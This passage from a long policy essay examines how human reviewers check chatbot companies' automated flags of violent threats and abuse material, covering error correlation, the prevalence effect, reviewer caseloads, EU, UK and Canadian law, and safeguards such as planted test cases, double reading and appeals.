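Two other figures come from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that opposes this kind of scanning. LinkedIn manually reviewed 75 accounts that it had reported to European authorities after matches with known images, and confirmed abuse material in only 31. Its reviewers could check this by looking at the files. Facebook studied 150 accounts that had been reported to the authorities and judged that 75 per cent had shared images without malice, for reasons such as outrage or a bad joke. EFF cites both figures as evidence that scanning is inaccurate, but Facebook's figure concerns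 why people shared the images, which a scan doesn't show even when it correctly identifies an image as illegal.

### What a reviewer can find out

In principle, people are better equipped than a classifier to find out what someone means, because they can call a school, compare the story with what they know of family life, or ask the user directly. The Houston father's case ended because a detective asked and the father had messages to show him, so the detective didn't need to be good at spotting liars.

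A reviewer at a chatbot company has the conversation and perhaps the account's history, and life experience helps in interpreting them. Someone who has written fiction may notice that a violent passage has a narrator and has been redrafted, and a parent may recognise a teenager showing off. But language models have also learned from a lot of fiction and teenage boasting, so reviewers have less of an advantage over them than over older classifiers, which mostly reacted to particular words. Experience can also mislead, especially when the user's age, dialect or culture differs from the reviewer's.

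Asking the user would add information that neither the reviewer nor the machine has. But it would also warn a dangerous person, reveal to a harmless one that a stranger has been reading their messages, and take time that an imminent threat may not allow. A bare denial would be very weak evidence, because people are bad at detecting lies. Asking is more useful when the user can offer something to check, such as the rest of the manuscript or an email from a theatre group. According to OpenAI's description of its procedure, users can explain themselves when they appeal a ban, but by then the company may already have referred them to the police.

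### Why the errors have to differ

A reviewer can correct the machine only on cases that the machine gets wrong and the reviewer gets right. The earlier example, in which a reviewer dismissed 99 in 100 false flags, relied on the generous assumption that the two make unrelated mistakes. Suppose the reviewer, like the machine, would misjudge 1 per cent of harmless people picked at random. If their mistakes are unrelated, the reviewer will uphold only 1 per cent of the false flags. But if some harmless people look dangerous to anyone who reads their messages, the machine will tend to flag those people, and the reviewer will uphold more than 1 per cent of the false flags.

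When two judges each err at a rate f, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both are wrong about the same person is:

f² + ρf(1 − f)

A correlation of 0 means that their mistakes are unrelated, and 1 means that they misjudge exactly the same people. With f = 0.01 and the million users of the earlier example, the results are:

| Correlation between errors (ρ) | Share of false flags the reviewer upholds | Harmless users wrongly sent on |
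|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | about 100 |
| 0.1 | 11% | about 1,090 |
| 0.5 | 51% | about 5,050 |
| 1 | 100% | 9,999 |

Even a small overlap between the reviewer's errors and the machine's multiplies the false alarms that survive review about elevenfold. The one advantage of overlap is that a reviewer who judges intent as the machine does will also dismiss fewer of its correct flags, but a reviewer who always agrees with the machine changes none of its decisions.

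Nobody has published the correlation for chatbot reviewers, but there are reasons to expect a substantial one. The reviewer and the classifier work from the same text, as the AI tool and the moderator both worked from Mark's photographs. Developers often train classifiers on human-written labels, so a classifier can learn people's misreadings along with their insights. The reviewer also knows that the system has flagged the conversation. When Berlin and Swanda use disagreement between models to find gaps in their definitions, they insist on models from different vendors, because models from one family share biases and their agreement is weak evidence. The same applies to a person and a machine that have learned to react to the same signs.

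Even if a reviewer's errors are independent of the AI's, review may not improve decisions when the reviewer is a weak judge and has the final say. Suppose that a flag is 90 per cent likely to be right, which means odds of 9 to 1, and a reviewer with the average skill in Bond and DePaulo's data believes the user's innocent explanation. Such a reviewer believes 53 per cent of lies and 61 per cent of truths, so the odds should fall only to 9 × 53/61, or about 7.8 to 1. The flag is still 89 per cent likely to be right, but a reviewer with the final say can close the case because they believed the user.

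A fact can change the odds far more than a reviewer's impression of the user. Suppose the reviewer finds a doctor's message asking for the photographs, and such a message is 100 times as likely to exist if the father is innocent as if he is guilty. The odds that the flag is right fall from 9 to 1 to about 1 to 11, which lowers the probability from 90 per cent to about 8. The detective in Houston had evidence of roughly this kind. A reviewer who can't look beyond the conversation will sometimes find such a fact there, in a chapter heading or a receipt, but otherwise has only an impression of the user to weigh against the machine's verdict.

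## Can human review keep up with the number of flags?

Reviewers who judge intent well can still miss real threats when each one is mixed in with hundreds of false flags. The example below shows how, using invented numbers and a threat ten times rarer than in the earlier example of a million users.

Suppose 100 of a service's 10 million users are planning violence in a given month. The system flags 90 of them, along with 0.1 per cent of everyone else, or about 10,000 harmless people. Reviewers uphold 80 per cent of the true flags and 1 per cent of the false ones, so they send on 72 dangerous people and about 100 harmless ones.

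Fewer than 1 in 100 flags were correct before review, compared with about 42 in 100 of those that remain afterwards. Reviewers have spared about 9,900 harmless people a ban or a police visit, which is a strong argument for having them. They have also dismissed 18 real threats, and the system never flagged another 10, so 28 dangerous people get through.

That split depends on the invented rates. If reviewers upheld 95 per cent of the true flags, they would wrongly dismiss the flags on only four or five people, and most of the misses would come from the system. Either way, a company that audited only its referrals would find none of the 28.

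### Lowering the threshold

After an attack, a company may want to lower the score at which its system raises a flag. The table extends the example to two lower thresholds, also invented, and assumes that reviewers stay equally accurate and spend ten minutes on each flag.

| Threshold | Dangerous users flagged | Harmless users flagged | Dangerous users sent on | Harmless users sent on | Reading time |
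|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 10,000 | 72 | 100 | 1,680 hours |
| Lower | 97 | 50,000 | 78 | 500 | 8,350 hours |
| Lowest | 99 | 200,000 | 79 | 2,000 | 33,350 hours |

Moving from the original threshold to the lower one finds five or six more dangerous people but also sends on 400 more harmless people, about 70 for each additional dangerous person. Moving from there to the lowest threshold finds one or two more dangerous people and sends on another 1,500 harmless ones.

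If a reviewer can read for 120 hours a month, the company needs 14 reviewers at the original threshold, 70 at the lower one and 278 at the lowest. If it kept only 14, they would have two minutes per flag at the lower threshold and 30 seconds at the lowest. Reviewing that quickly could cancel out the gain from lowering the threshold. With 97 dangerous users in the queue, reviewers have to uphold at least 74 per cent of the true flags to find the 72 people they found before. If they upheld only 60 per cent, they would find 58.

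The reviewers could instead keep spending ten minutes on each flag and start with the highest scores. They would then read roughly the same 10,000 flags as before, and the extra ones would go unread.

### The prevalence effect

People miss a larger share of the things they are searching for when those things are rare, even if they are just as easy to see. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for target objects in cluttered images, a task resembling baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the images contained one, 16 per cent when one image in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in 100 did.

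In a follow-up two years later, Wolfe and colleagues attributed the effect to people demanding more evidence before they report a target, rather than losing the ability to see it. Someone who has correctly said "no" 200 times in a row needs more persuading to say "yes". Demanding more evidence also reduces false alarms, so a reviewer with the same habit might look efficient.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found the effect among radiologists at work. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 normal ones to a hospital's ordinary screening, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half had cancer, they missed 12 per cent.

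Fleck and Mitroff (2007) doubted that the effect was so general. In their experiments, many misses came from people who answered too fast and caught the mistake when they could correct their last answer. A reviewer who can reopen a case may correct some errors in the same way. The mammogram result is harder to explain by haste.

In the invented queue, 0.9 per cent of the flags are true at the original threshold and about 0.2 per cent at the lower one. If reviewers missed 30 per cent of the true flags, as Wolfe's volunteers did with targets when only 1 per cent of images contained one, they would find 63 of the 90 dangerous users instead of 72. The real miss rate could be higher or lower, because a threat in a conversation can be much less distinct than a knife in a suitcase, but a reviewer usually has longer to look for it.

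Short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback helped Wolfe's volunteers keep a sensible standard during later stretches when targets were rare. A company could give its reviewers similar practice with known threats. Practice with known false flags might make them more likely to dismiss flags, so the company would need to know whether its reviewers more often miss real threats or mistake false flags for threats.

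### Caseloads and working conditions

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes its reviewers' caseloads, so most of the available evidence is about people who label or rate AI output for contractors. These workers spend less time on each item than a careful threat assessment would take.

The sociologist Casilli, in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, quotes the newspaper's report on workers whom Google hires through GlobalLogic to rate and moderate its AI products. One worker described dozens of tasks a day with ten minutes for each, and said that the pressure had given her panic attacks and that her employer offered no mental health support. The newspaper interviewed only ten current and former workers out of thousands, so it is unclear how typical she is. Ten minutes might be enough to rate a search summary, but it is very little time to read weeks of someone's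 conversations and decide whether to call the police.

The material can also harm the people who read it. Popular Science's *Building ChatGPT’s AI content filters devastated workers’ mental health* describes a *Time* investigation into Sama, a contractor that supplied workers to label toxic text for OpenAI's filters. Sama paid some of them as little as $2 an hour, and former employees reported post-traumatic stress disorder. *The Repost* (2026), a newsletter from the Australian university RMIT, quotes a man who tested Meta's safety guardrails by spending "days on end pretending to be suicidal or a paedophile".

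Meta agreed to provide counselling for its moderators in a 2020 legal settlement, and it lets reviewers blur images or remove their colour. RMIT adds that an Australian study has questioned how well those techniques work. They would not help a reviewer of typed threats, who has to read the details to judge how serious the threats are.

These accounts describe distress but do not measure accuracy. A reviewer who has read violent fantasies all week might start to see danger everywhere and make more referrals, or stop reacting to it and make fewer. High turnover would also mean losing experienced reviewers, and experience protected people from automation bias in several experiments.

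### The scale at OpenAI

In the first half of 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports, about 700 a day, to the CyberTipline, the American system for reporting child sexual exploitation. If that rate continued, OpenAI made roughly 300 such reports for each of its 200-odd police referrals in the third quarter.

A reviewer can often confirm abuse material by looking at a file, but a referral over planned violence takes much more judgement because the reviewer has to predict what someone will do.

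Human review is feasible at this scale. If a person spent ten minutes on each of the 126,597 reports, the work would take about 21,000 hours, which 29 reviewers could do in six months at 120 hours a month each. But the reports exclude flags that staff dismissed. If OpenAI's staff dismissed nine flags for every report they made, the company would need about 290 reviewers for child safety alone. OpenAI has not said how many of the reports a person checked.

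The company also lists 28 emergency requests for user data from government agencies over the same six months, an average of 14 a quarter. OpenAI now reports possible threats to the police many times more often than the police make emergency requests to it, so its choice of cases matters more than theirs.

The referral count is far lower than the invented rates would produce. At those rates, a service with 500 million users, fewer than ChatGPT has, would collect about 500,000 false flags a month, and its reviewers would send on about 8,600 cases. Some of those cases might end in a ban without a referral, but the gap still suggests that real threats are much rarer than in the example, that OpenAI flags conversations much more selectively, or that its staff set a much higher bar for calling the police. In the last two cases, more real threats would probably be missed. As Rijo notes, OpenAI did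 not say how many users or conversations its referrals came from, so it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

Not every failure of human review comes from having too many flags. About a dozen employees discussed the Tumbler Ridge account, which is far more attention than any company could give to each flag. More reviewers would not have changed the managers' decision.

### AI that sorts the queue

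A company can shorten the queue by having a more capable model read every flag and send only the most worrying to human reviewers. OpenAI's *transparency and content moderation* page is consistent with something like this. It describes detection by classifiers and reasoning models and says that staff may review what they flag, but it doesn't promise that staff will review all of it.

Suppose the second model sends reviewers 1,000 of the 10,090 flags in the example, including 85 of the 90 true ones. Reading time falls from 1,680 hours to 167. If reviewers still uphold 80 per cent of the true flags they read, they find 68 dangerous people, four fewer than before.

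The prevalence effect could more than make up for that loss. True flags now make up 8.5 per cent of the queue instead of 0.9 per cent, so reviewers may be less inclined to dismiss them. If reviewers missed true flags at the rates Wolfe's volunteers missed targets, 30 per cent in the long queue and 16 per cent in the short one, they would find 63 dangerous people without the sorting and 71 with it, even though the model had discarded five real threats.

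Harmless users might gain much less, because the false flags that the model passes to reviewers are the ones that look most dangerous, and reviewers will probably uphold more than 1 per cent of them. In the worst case, the 1,000 include all 100 harmless people whom reviewers would have misjudged in the full queue, and reviewers misjudge every one of them.

The company could still truthfully say that a trained person had checked every referral, but a person would have made the final decision on only the 1,000 people whom two models had selected out of 10 million. The second model would have closed 9,090 cases without human review, and the company would see any mistakes among them as successful filtering.

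### Platforms replacing moderators

Social media companies have given AI some of the work that moderators used to do. In March 2026, Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* reported that Meta would cut back on contractors such as Accenture and had started testing tools built on large language models to sift posts and enforce its rules. RMIT reported in July that TikTok planned to cut 300 jobs. TikTok had already made an earlier round of cuts. *TikTok lays off hundreds of content moderators, replaces them with AI*, by midian182, reported that a union expected about 300 people in London to lose their jobs in that round, which came a week before a vote on unionisation.

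These cuts followed several years of layoffs. Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* (2025) describes rolling job losses in the field at Meta, Google and Microsoft, so AI was not the only reason teams shrank.

By June 2026, AI had replaced some of Meta's human moderation, according to the OECD's *Meta Replaces Human Content Moderators with AI, Raising Rights Concerns* (2026). The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, warned of systematic errors across millions of decisions. The OECD's monitor classed the change as a hazard rather than an incident because nobody had yet documented any harm.

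The Board's worry is sound even if the AI makes fewer mistakes than the people it replaces. If one of 50 reviewers mistakes violent song lyrics for threats, about one fan in 50 is misjudged, and a colleague may notice. A model that makes the same mistake misjudges nearly every fan. But a company can correct a model once and rerun it on old cases, which is much harder with 50 people. Someone has to discover the error first, and a company that has dismissed most of its reviewers has fewer people who could.

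PwC's *Trust and Safety Outlook 2026* predicts that automation will take over routine moderation and make complex, high-consequence work more important. The consultancy advises companies on such changes, so it has an interest in describing them as an upgrade. If the prediction is right, the remaining reviewers will spend their days on the most disturbing cases, with fewer easy ones in between. They will also see less ordinary, harmless talk, which they need to know well to recognise what is unusual.

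The reported cuts concern social media posts. OpenAI still says that trained people review flags about violence, though it will likely face the same cost pressure as the number of flags grows.

### Checking what the system did not flag

Reviewers who choose some cases without the AI's help can find problems that it cannot detect. Chohlas-Wood (2026) simulated this for SNAP, the American food-aid programme, in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*. From October 2027, states that pay at least 6 per cent of benefit money wrongly will have to pay part of the cost of benefits, so many states want to check cases before paying.

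The simulation used federal audit records, which show what mistakes caseworkers made and how. Chohlas-Wood assumed that an AI tool would flag 80 per cent of the errors that left a trace in the case file, such as a mistyped wage, and that 80 per cent of its flags would be right. The tool could not detect a job that the applicant never mentioned. A reviewer would take five minutes per flag and correct 80 per cent of the real errors. Without a flag, the reviewer would take ten minutes to check one part of a case, such as earned income, and have a 50 per cent chance of correcting the errors there.

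Twenty-seven jurisdictions started at or above 6 per cent. Checking only the AI's flags brought 19 of them below it. Ordinary review of the cases that a statistical model rated riskiest brought down 25, and checking the flags and then giving unflagged cases an ordinary review brought down 26. When Chohlas-Wood assumed that the AI could detect fewer kinds of error, checking the flags alone worked in only 14 jurisdictions, but the combination still worked in 25. Adding ordinary review made the result depend much less on how good the AI was. Ordinary review by itself cost about seven times as much as the combination in the median jurisdiction where both worked.

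These results depend on assumed rates because the simulation did not use an actual AI tool. Real reviewers may also take longer or correct fewer errors. The comparison is still useful because neither an undeclared job nor a user's unstated intent leaves a trace for the AI to detect.

The remedy works poorly for violence because violence is much rarer than payment errors. States in the simulation were paying at least 6 per cent of the money wrongly, so a reviewer who opened an unflagged file had a fair chance of finding a mistake. In the example of 10 million users, a reviewer's chances of finding a real case depend heavily on which users they check.

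| Where reviewers look | Users | Dangerous users among them | Cases to read per dangerous user | Reading time per dangerous user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags that the sorting model closed | 9,090 | 5 | 1,800 | 300 hours |
| Users just below the original threshold | 40,000 | 7 | 5,700 | 950 hours |
| Everyone else | 9.95 million | 3 | 3.3 million | 550,000 hours |

The figures come from the invented rates above and assume that the reviewer recognises every dangerous user on sight. The last row shows that reading everyone else's conversations at random is impractical. Checking a sample of the closed flags takes much less work and invades less privacy, because the system has already picked those conversations out. It could also show that the sorting model was wrongly closing cases in one language or for one kind of user, long before a missed attack revealed the problem.

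Reports from other people can also reveal cases without relying on the classifier. The woman who is suing OpenAI over her former partner says she wrote to the company in November 2025 with evidence that he was abusing her. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI called the situation "extremely serious and troubling" and promised to investigate, but reportedly never followed up. Police arrested him two months later. Someone has to check such reports because they can be malicious or mistaken. But a person who knows the user can supply facts missing from the chat, and reading one letter takes much less time than searching thousands of accounts.

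## What makes a human review more than a formality?

A company can say that a person checked a case whether the reviewer approved the flag in 30 seconds or studied the conversation for an hour. European law is meant to distinguish between these reviews, because a company could otherwise escape the rules on automated decisions by paying someone to approve them without examining them.

### When the law treats a decision as automated

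The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. Article 22 allows exceptions where a contract requires such a decision, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the company must at least let the person ask for a human to step in, give their side and contest the result.

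The word "solely" gives companies a reason to add a person at the end of the process. The EU's data protection authorities ruled out the crudest version of this, a token check, in guidelines they finalised in 2018. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and has to consider all the relevant data.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023. A lender had turned down a loan applicant after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scored them. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that otherwise the applicant could get no proper explanation, since the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA could say it hadn't made the decision.

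By the same reasoning, if a chatbot company's reviewers uphold nearly every flag, the flag itself might count as the decision. The comparison is imperfect because SCHUFA and the lender were separate companies. An April 2023 ruling by the Amsterdam Court of Appeal is a closer match. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud, and said its staff had reviewed the cases. The court found that the staff's role was little more than symbolic and treated the decisions as automated.

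Those drivers lost their work. Losing a ChatGPT account usually matters less, so it is unclear whether an ordinary ban is serious enough for Article 22, though a ban that cuts someone off from their job might be. A referral to the police is much more likely to qualify. No court appears to have ruled on either.

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone applying the test has to consider how far profiling produced the result. The Act lets ministers further define meaningful involvement. It also allows more automated decisions than before, provided that people can contest them. Stricter limits remain for decisions that rely on sensitive data such as health information, which conversations that suggest violence often contain. As in the EU, a referral probably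 falls within the rule, but an ordinary ban may not.

### Oversight and complaints

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and remain aware of automation bias. Awareness is a modest safeguard, since the students in Skitka's flight simulator knew that the aid could be wrong and still followed most of its wrong recommendations. Another, more practical article requires organisations using these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

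These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Even then, they probably won't apply to a chatbot company's bans or referrals. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that assess whether a person will offend, but only when the police or someone acting on their behalf uses them. A company that scans its own users and calls the police on its own initiative seems to fall outside the list. The Act also bans systems that predict crimes solely from profiling or personality traits. That ban is already in force, but a company would argue that it doesn't apply because the company assesses what a user wrote.

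The Digital Services Act adds a human check after a decision. Online platforms must give users at least six months to complain about a suspended or closed account, and qualified staff must supervise the decisions on those complaints, which can't be made solely by automated means. The rule covers bans but not referrals, and it applies only to services that spread users' content to the public, which a private chat doesn't do. OpenAI lists yearly reports under the Act on its website, so it evidently accepts that the law covers some of its services.

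OpenAI's general appeals policy is worded more loosely than the Act. OpenAI "may notify" a user of the reasons for a decision and "may reassess" it after an appeal by email, whereas a platform under the Act must give reasons and decide the complaint. OpenAI does promise to reverse its action if an appeal succeeds.

### Duties to report a threat

All these rules protect the person whom the system flags. Dismissing a flag can lead to someone else's death, but the rules give potential victims no right to a careful review. Other laws address that danger, usually by requiring companies to report more.

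The Digital Services Act requires any service that stores users' content to inform the authorities promptly if it suspects a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. Suspicion is a lower threshold than OpenAI's "imminent and credible" risk. If a court decided that a chatbot stores content in the relevant sense, many referrals in Europe would become compulsory. American federal law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material they find, but when there is a threat to life, it only permits communications providers to disclose messages in an emergency.

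In Canada, it is uncertain whether OpenAI had any duty to report the Tumbler Ridge user, according to JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* (2026). On 10 June 2026, the government tabled Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Online Harms AI Audit* calls the first Canadian bill to put direct safety duties on AI chatbots. Its provisions include emergency measures in crisis situations and a duty to publish Digital Safety Plans, which would report how a company had met its obligations, according to the Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*.

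Companies would also have to report their criteria and processes for notifying the police, JURIST says. According to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*, a new Digital Safety Commission would issue guidelines on when companies should tell the Royal Canadian Mounted Police about content that may signal a deadly or seriously harmful act. On these descriptions, the bill would not order companies to report a particular threat. The Commission would also take complaints from people dissatisfied with a platform's response, but only about making certain content inaccessible, so this would not help a wrongly banned chatbot user.

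The bill is not yet law. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported that by 5 December the House of Commons heritage committee had one day of public testimony left and was due to consider amendments in the new year. Both the House and the Senate must then pass the bill (CityNews, *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking*, 2026). The government has a majority, so the minister will largely decide what changes.

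Critics of hate speech rules worry that the threat of multimillion-dollar fines will make platforms remove too much. Guidelines on notifying the police could similarly lead companies to report too many people, since they would run little risk of a fine for doing so.

### Judging before seeing the machine's verdict

A company can hide the system's score and explanation until the reviewer has written down their own reading of the conversation. The reviewer still knows that the conversation was flagged, but not how strongly or why.

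In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi et al., 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists examined X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Recording the provisional answer didn't lengthen the task.

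In the override formula, this raises both w and r, so reviewers correct more of the machine's mistakes but also overturn more of its correct verdicts. It suits a company whose reviewers uphold too many verdicts, but would harm one whose reviewers already dismiss real threats. It costs little to run.

### Prompts that force deliberate thought

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared several ways of slowing people down. Their 199 participants chose which ingredient to replace in a meal to cut its carbohydrates while keeping its flavour, with suggestions from a simulated AI. Some had to choose before seeing the suggestion, some had to click to see it, and others had to wait for it. People relied less on wrong suggestions with these designs than when they were shown the suggestion and an explanation straight away.

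Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than others, so they would help least with the reviewers who most need it. The participants' task, choosing a side dish, is very different from judging a threat, but the basic problem of accepting a suggestion without thinking is the same.

In the earlier example of 10,090 flags a month, a compulsory 30-second wait would take 84 hours, or 5 per cent of the reviewers' reading time. A written question would probably use the time better than a blank screen. For instance, the form could ask what the reviewer would expect to find in the account if the user were writing a novel, and whether it is there. A reviewer who has answered the same question 500 times may start pasting the same answer, so someone would have to read the answers now and then.

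### AI-generated counter-arguments

A second model could argue against the flag. The best evidence that this helps comes from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). Human judges answered questions about a story they couldn't read, while two AI debaters that had read it argued for opposite answers and quoted from it. The judges were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without the debate. But Recchia's participants did no better overall after reading AI-written arguments for both answers.

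In the debate experiment, the quotations gave the judges information they were missing. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024), which used weaker AI models as judges, found that debate clearly outperformed letting the judge answer directly when the debaters knew more than the judge. Results on other tasks were mixed. A counter-argument should therefore help most when an account holds months of chats, too many for a reviewer to read in full, because it can point to relevant details, such as the chapter headings in a conversation from March.

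A fluent model can write an innocent explanation for anyone's behavior, including an attacker's. A company could limit this risk by requiring the model to base its explanations only on exact quotations, which software can check against the account.

### Planted cases with known answers

Airports test their baggage screeners with software that inserts the image of a fake weapon into the scan of a real bag, then tells the screener that it was a test. Evans and colleagues used much the same method when they added known cancer cases to a hospital's normal screening. A chatbot company could estimate w and r directly by planting threatening and harmless conversations in its review queue.

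A larger test measures a team's catch rate more precisely. If a team catches 80 per cent of threats, a test with 50 planted threats could easily put the figure anywhere from 69 to 91 per cent. With 200, the range narrows to about 74 to 86. Giving each of the 14 reviewers in the earlier example 200 planted threats a year, at ten minutes each, would take about 470 hours, or 2 per cent of their combined annual reading time. It would also raise the share of true threats in the queue from 0.9 to about 3 per cent, which may itself counter the tendency to miss rare things.

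Planted cases for testing reviewers are hard to write. Staff who invent a would-be attacker will produce the kind they already know how to spot. Conversations from closed criminal cases would be more realistic, but there are few of them, and some reviewers will have read about them in the news. The company must also be able to withdraw a planted case before anyone reports the fictional user to the police.

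Of all these measures, planted cases should come first, because a company needs them to find out whether any of the others work.

### A second independent reader

Many European breast-screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram. In a 2008 review, Taylor and Potts found that double reading slightly increased the number of cancers detected. Double reading also slightly reduced the number of women called back for more tests when a further step settled disagreements.

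The effect of a second reader depends on which cases they read and whose decision stands when the readers disagree. The table compares four arrangements using the earlier example, in which reviewers uphold 80 per cent of 90 true flags and 1 per cent of 10,000 false ones. It assumes the readers make unrelated mistakes.

| Arrangement | Dangerous users sent on | Harmless users sent on | Reading time per month |
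|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 72 | 100 | 1,680 hours |
| Second reader checks upheld flags, and both must agree | 58 | 1 | 1,710 hours |
| Second reader checks dismissed flags and can revive them | 86 | 199 | 3,330 hours |
| Two readers for every flag, and a third settles disagreements | 81 | 3 | 3,400 hours |

Checking only the upheld flags costs very little, and a company anxious about wrongful police visits might choose it. But the second check wrongly clears 14 dangerous people whom the first reader had caught. Using two readers, with a third to settle disagreements, improves both columns at twice the cost. The real gains would be smaller because readers make some of the same mistakes. The company can keep their judgements partly independent by hiding the first reader's verdict from the second and by pairing people with different backgrounds.

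### Outside experts

A forensic psychologist or trained threat assessor knows more about violent people than most reviewers do, and one who works outside the company has less reason to fear a lawsuit or a manager.

The best experimental evidence comes from schools. Cornell, Allen and Fan (2012) randomly assigned 40 schools in Virginia to use threat assessment guidelines or carry on as before. In the schools using the guidelines, students who made threats were more likely to get counselling and a meeting with their parents, and less likely to get a long suspension. The trial was far too small to show whether the guidelines prevented attacks, but it suggests that assessors find responses between ignoring a threat and removing the person. A company that chooses only between dismissing a case and referring it lacks those intermediate responses.

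Cost limits how many cases experts can see. If an assessor spent three hours on each of the 172 cases that reviewers send on each month in the example, the work would take 516 hours, enough to occupy four or five full-time specialists. Few people have the training, and those who do would have to work without their usual interviews. A company would also have to share private conversations with an outsider, under strict confidentiality.

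### Limits on caseload

Naito's paper on review capacity states the basic constraint as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items, L is the time a proper review of each item takes, and C is the time reviewers have. If V × L exceeds C, reviewers either skip items or review them too quickly.

Giving reviewers less time can make their decisions worse. American patent examiners, for example, get fewer hours for each application when they are promoted. Naito cites evidence that they then search less, approve more applications, and approve weaker ones. They may approve more because a refusal takes more work to justify. Hurried reviewers of threats may likewise favour whichever verdict needs less paperwork, so the design of the form could affect who gets reported.

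A company can set a minimum time per case and cap each reviewer's daily number of cases. It then has to hire more reviewers, raise the threshold for a flag, or leave some flags unread. If the number of flags keeps growing, hiring only postpones the shortfall. Naito calculates that doubling capacity postpones it by 2.6 years when the load grows by 30 per cent a year.

Better detection can also reduce the number of cases people need to review. Kumari reports in *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* that, according to OpenAI, a new classifier for child abuse images cut the number needing review by 48 per cent in early internal tests while finding roughly as many abusive images. Detecting these images is easier than judging intent because the abuse is visible in the image.

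### Authority to overrule without penalty

*Keeping an Eye on AI* warns that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do it. Its framework requires overseers to understand when they need to act and to have the control to do so. In June 2025, the OpenAI employees who were alarmed by the Tumbler Ridge user lacked that control.

Reviewers therefore need protection when they dismiss a flag, and a way to escalate a case when managers don't share their alarm. But letting any one of a dozen reviewers send a case to the police would produce many more false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly sees danger in 1 per cent of harmless users, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of the twelve wrongly sees danger in a given harmless user is 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11 per cent. A better rule would let any reviewer send the case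 to an outside assessor, whom managers could overrule only by giving written reasons.

No experiment appears to have tested whether such protection makes reviewers more accurate. Aviation has a partial precedent in a reporting system run by NASA. American pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations to it can generally avoid a penalty. This gives regulators information they wouldn't otherwise get, but it also lets some careless people escape punishment. A company could still hold reviewers accountable for their results on planted cases, where it knows the right answer, rather than for the rare case that ends up in the news.

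### Notice and appeals

These measures will leave some errors, and often only the user can identify them. An appeal works only if the user knows what the company decided and why. The father Google reported couldn't rebut the later finding about a video because he had lost access to the video.

A company can easily tell a user about a ban, but notice of a police referral could warn a dangerous person before officers arrive. The Korean man who threatened Anthropic may have learned of his referral when officers came to search his apartment. A company could delay the notice for a fixed period, say 60 days, and extend it only if the police asked. By then an innocent user may already have suffered the worst of the harm, but could still correct the record, ask what the company sent, and complain if it had left out the chatbot's messages.

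Someone other than the original reviewer should decide the appeal and should see the new evidence first. Outside review would be even better. The Digital Services Act lets users of online platforms take a dispute to a certified independent body, but the body's decision doesn't bind the platform.

Companies and regulators often treat the share of successful appeals as a measure of accuracy, but it can be badly misleading. Suppose a company bans 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly. Thirty of the wrongly banned people appeal, along with 45 of the others, and the company restores 20 accounts, all of them wrongly banned. It has reversed 27 per cent of the appealed bans, although only 10 per cent of all its bans were wrong, and 80 innocent people remain banned. Now suppose a more tedious appeal form puts off most innocent users, so only six of them appeal and four win, while the 45 others still appeal.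 The reversal rate would fall to 8 per cent, making the company look more accurate even though 96 innocent people would remain banned.

### Reversible steps first

A mistaken 24-hour suspension locks the user out for only a day, so a company can accept more errors with suspensions than with bans. OpenAI follows this logic for child sexual abuse material. When its systems flag a request for such material, ChatGPT removes the conversation, pauses access for 24 hours, and shows a warning with links to support services. Kumari writes that repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, account closure and a police report. In October, OpenAI announced similar suspensions for users who keep returning to violence.

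A short suspension also gives reviewers time, so they don't have to choose between a hasty decision and leaving a possibly dangerous user with access.

For violence, however, the milder step isn't always safer. Someone with a rifle doesn't need ChatGPT to carry out an attack, and a suspension may anger them or send them to another chatbot. It also cuts off the conversation in which a reviewer might see a plan taking shape, as OpenAI's ban did in the Tumbler Ridge case. Keeping the account open with more cautious answers would preserve that evidence, but the company would be secretly watching a customer who may be harmless. When a threat is specific and imminent, the company should skip the intermediate steps.

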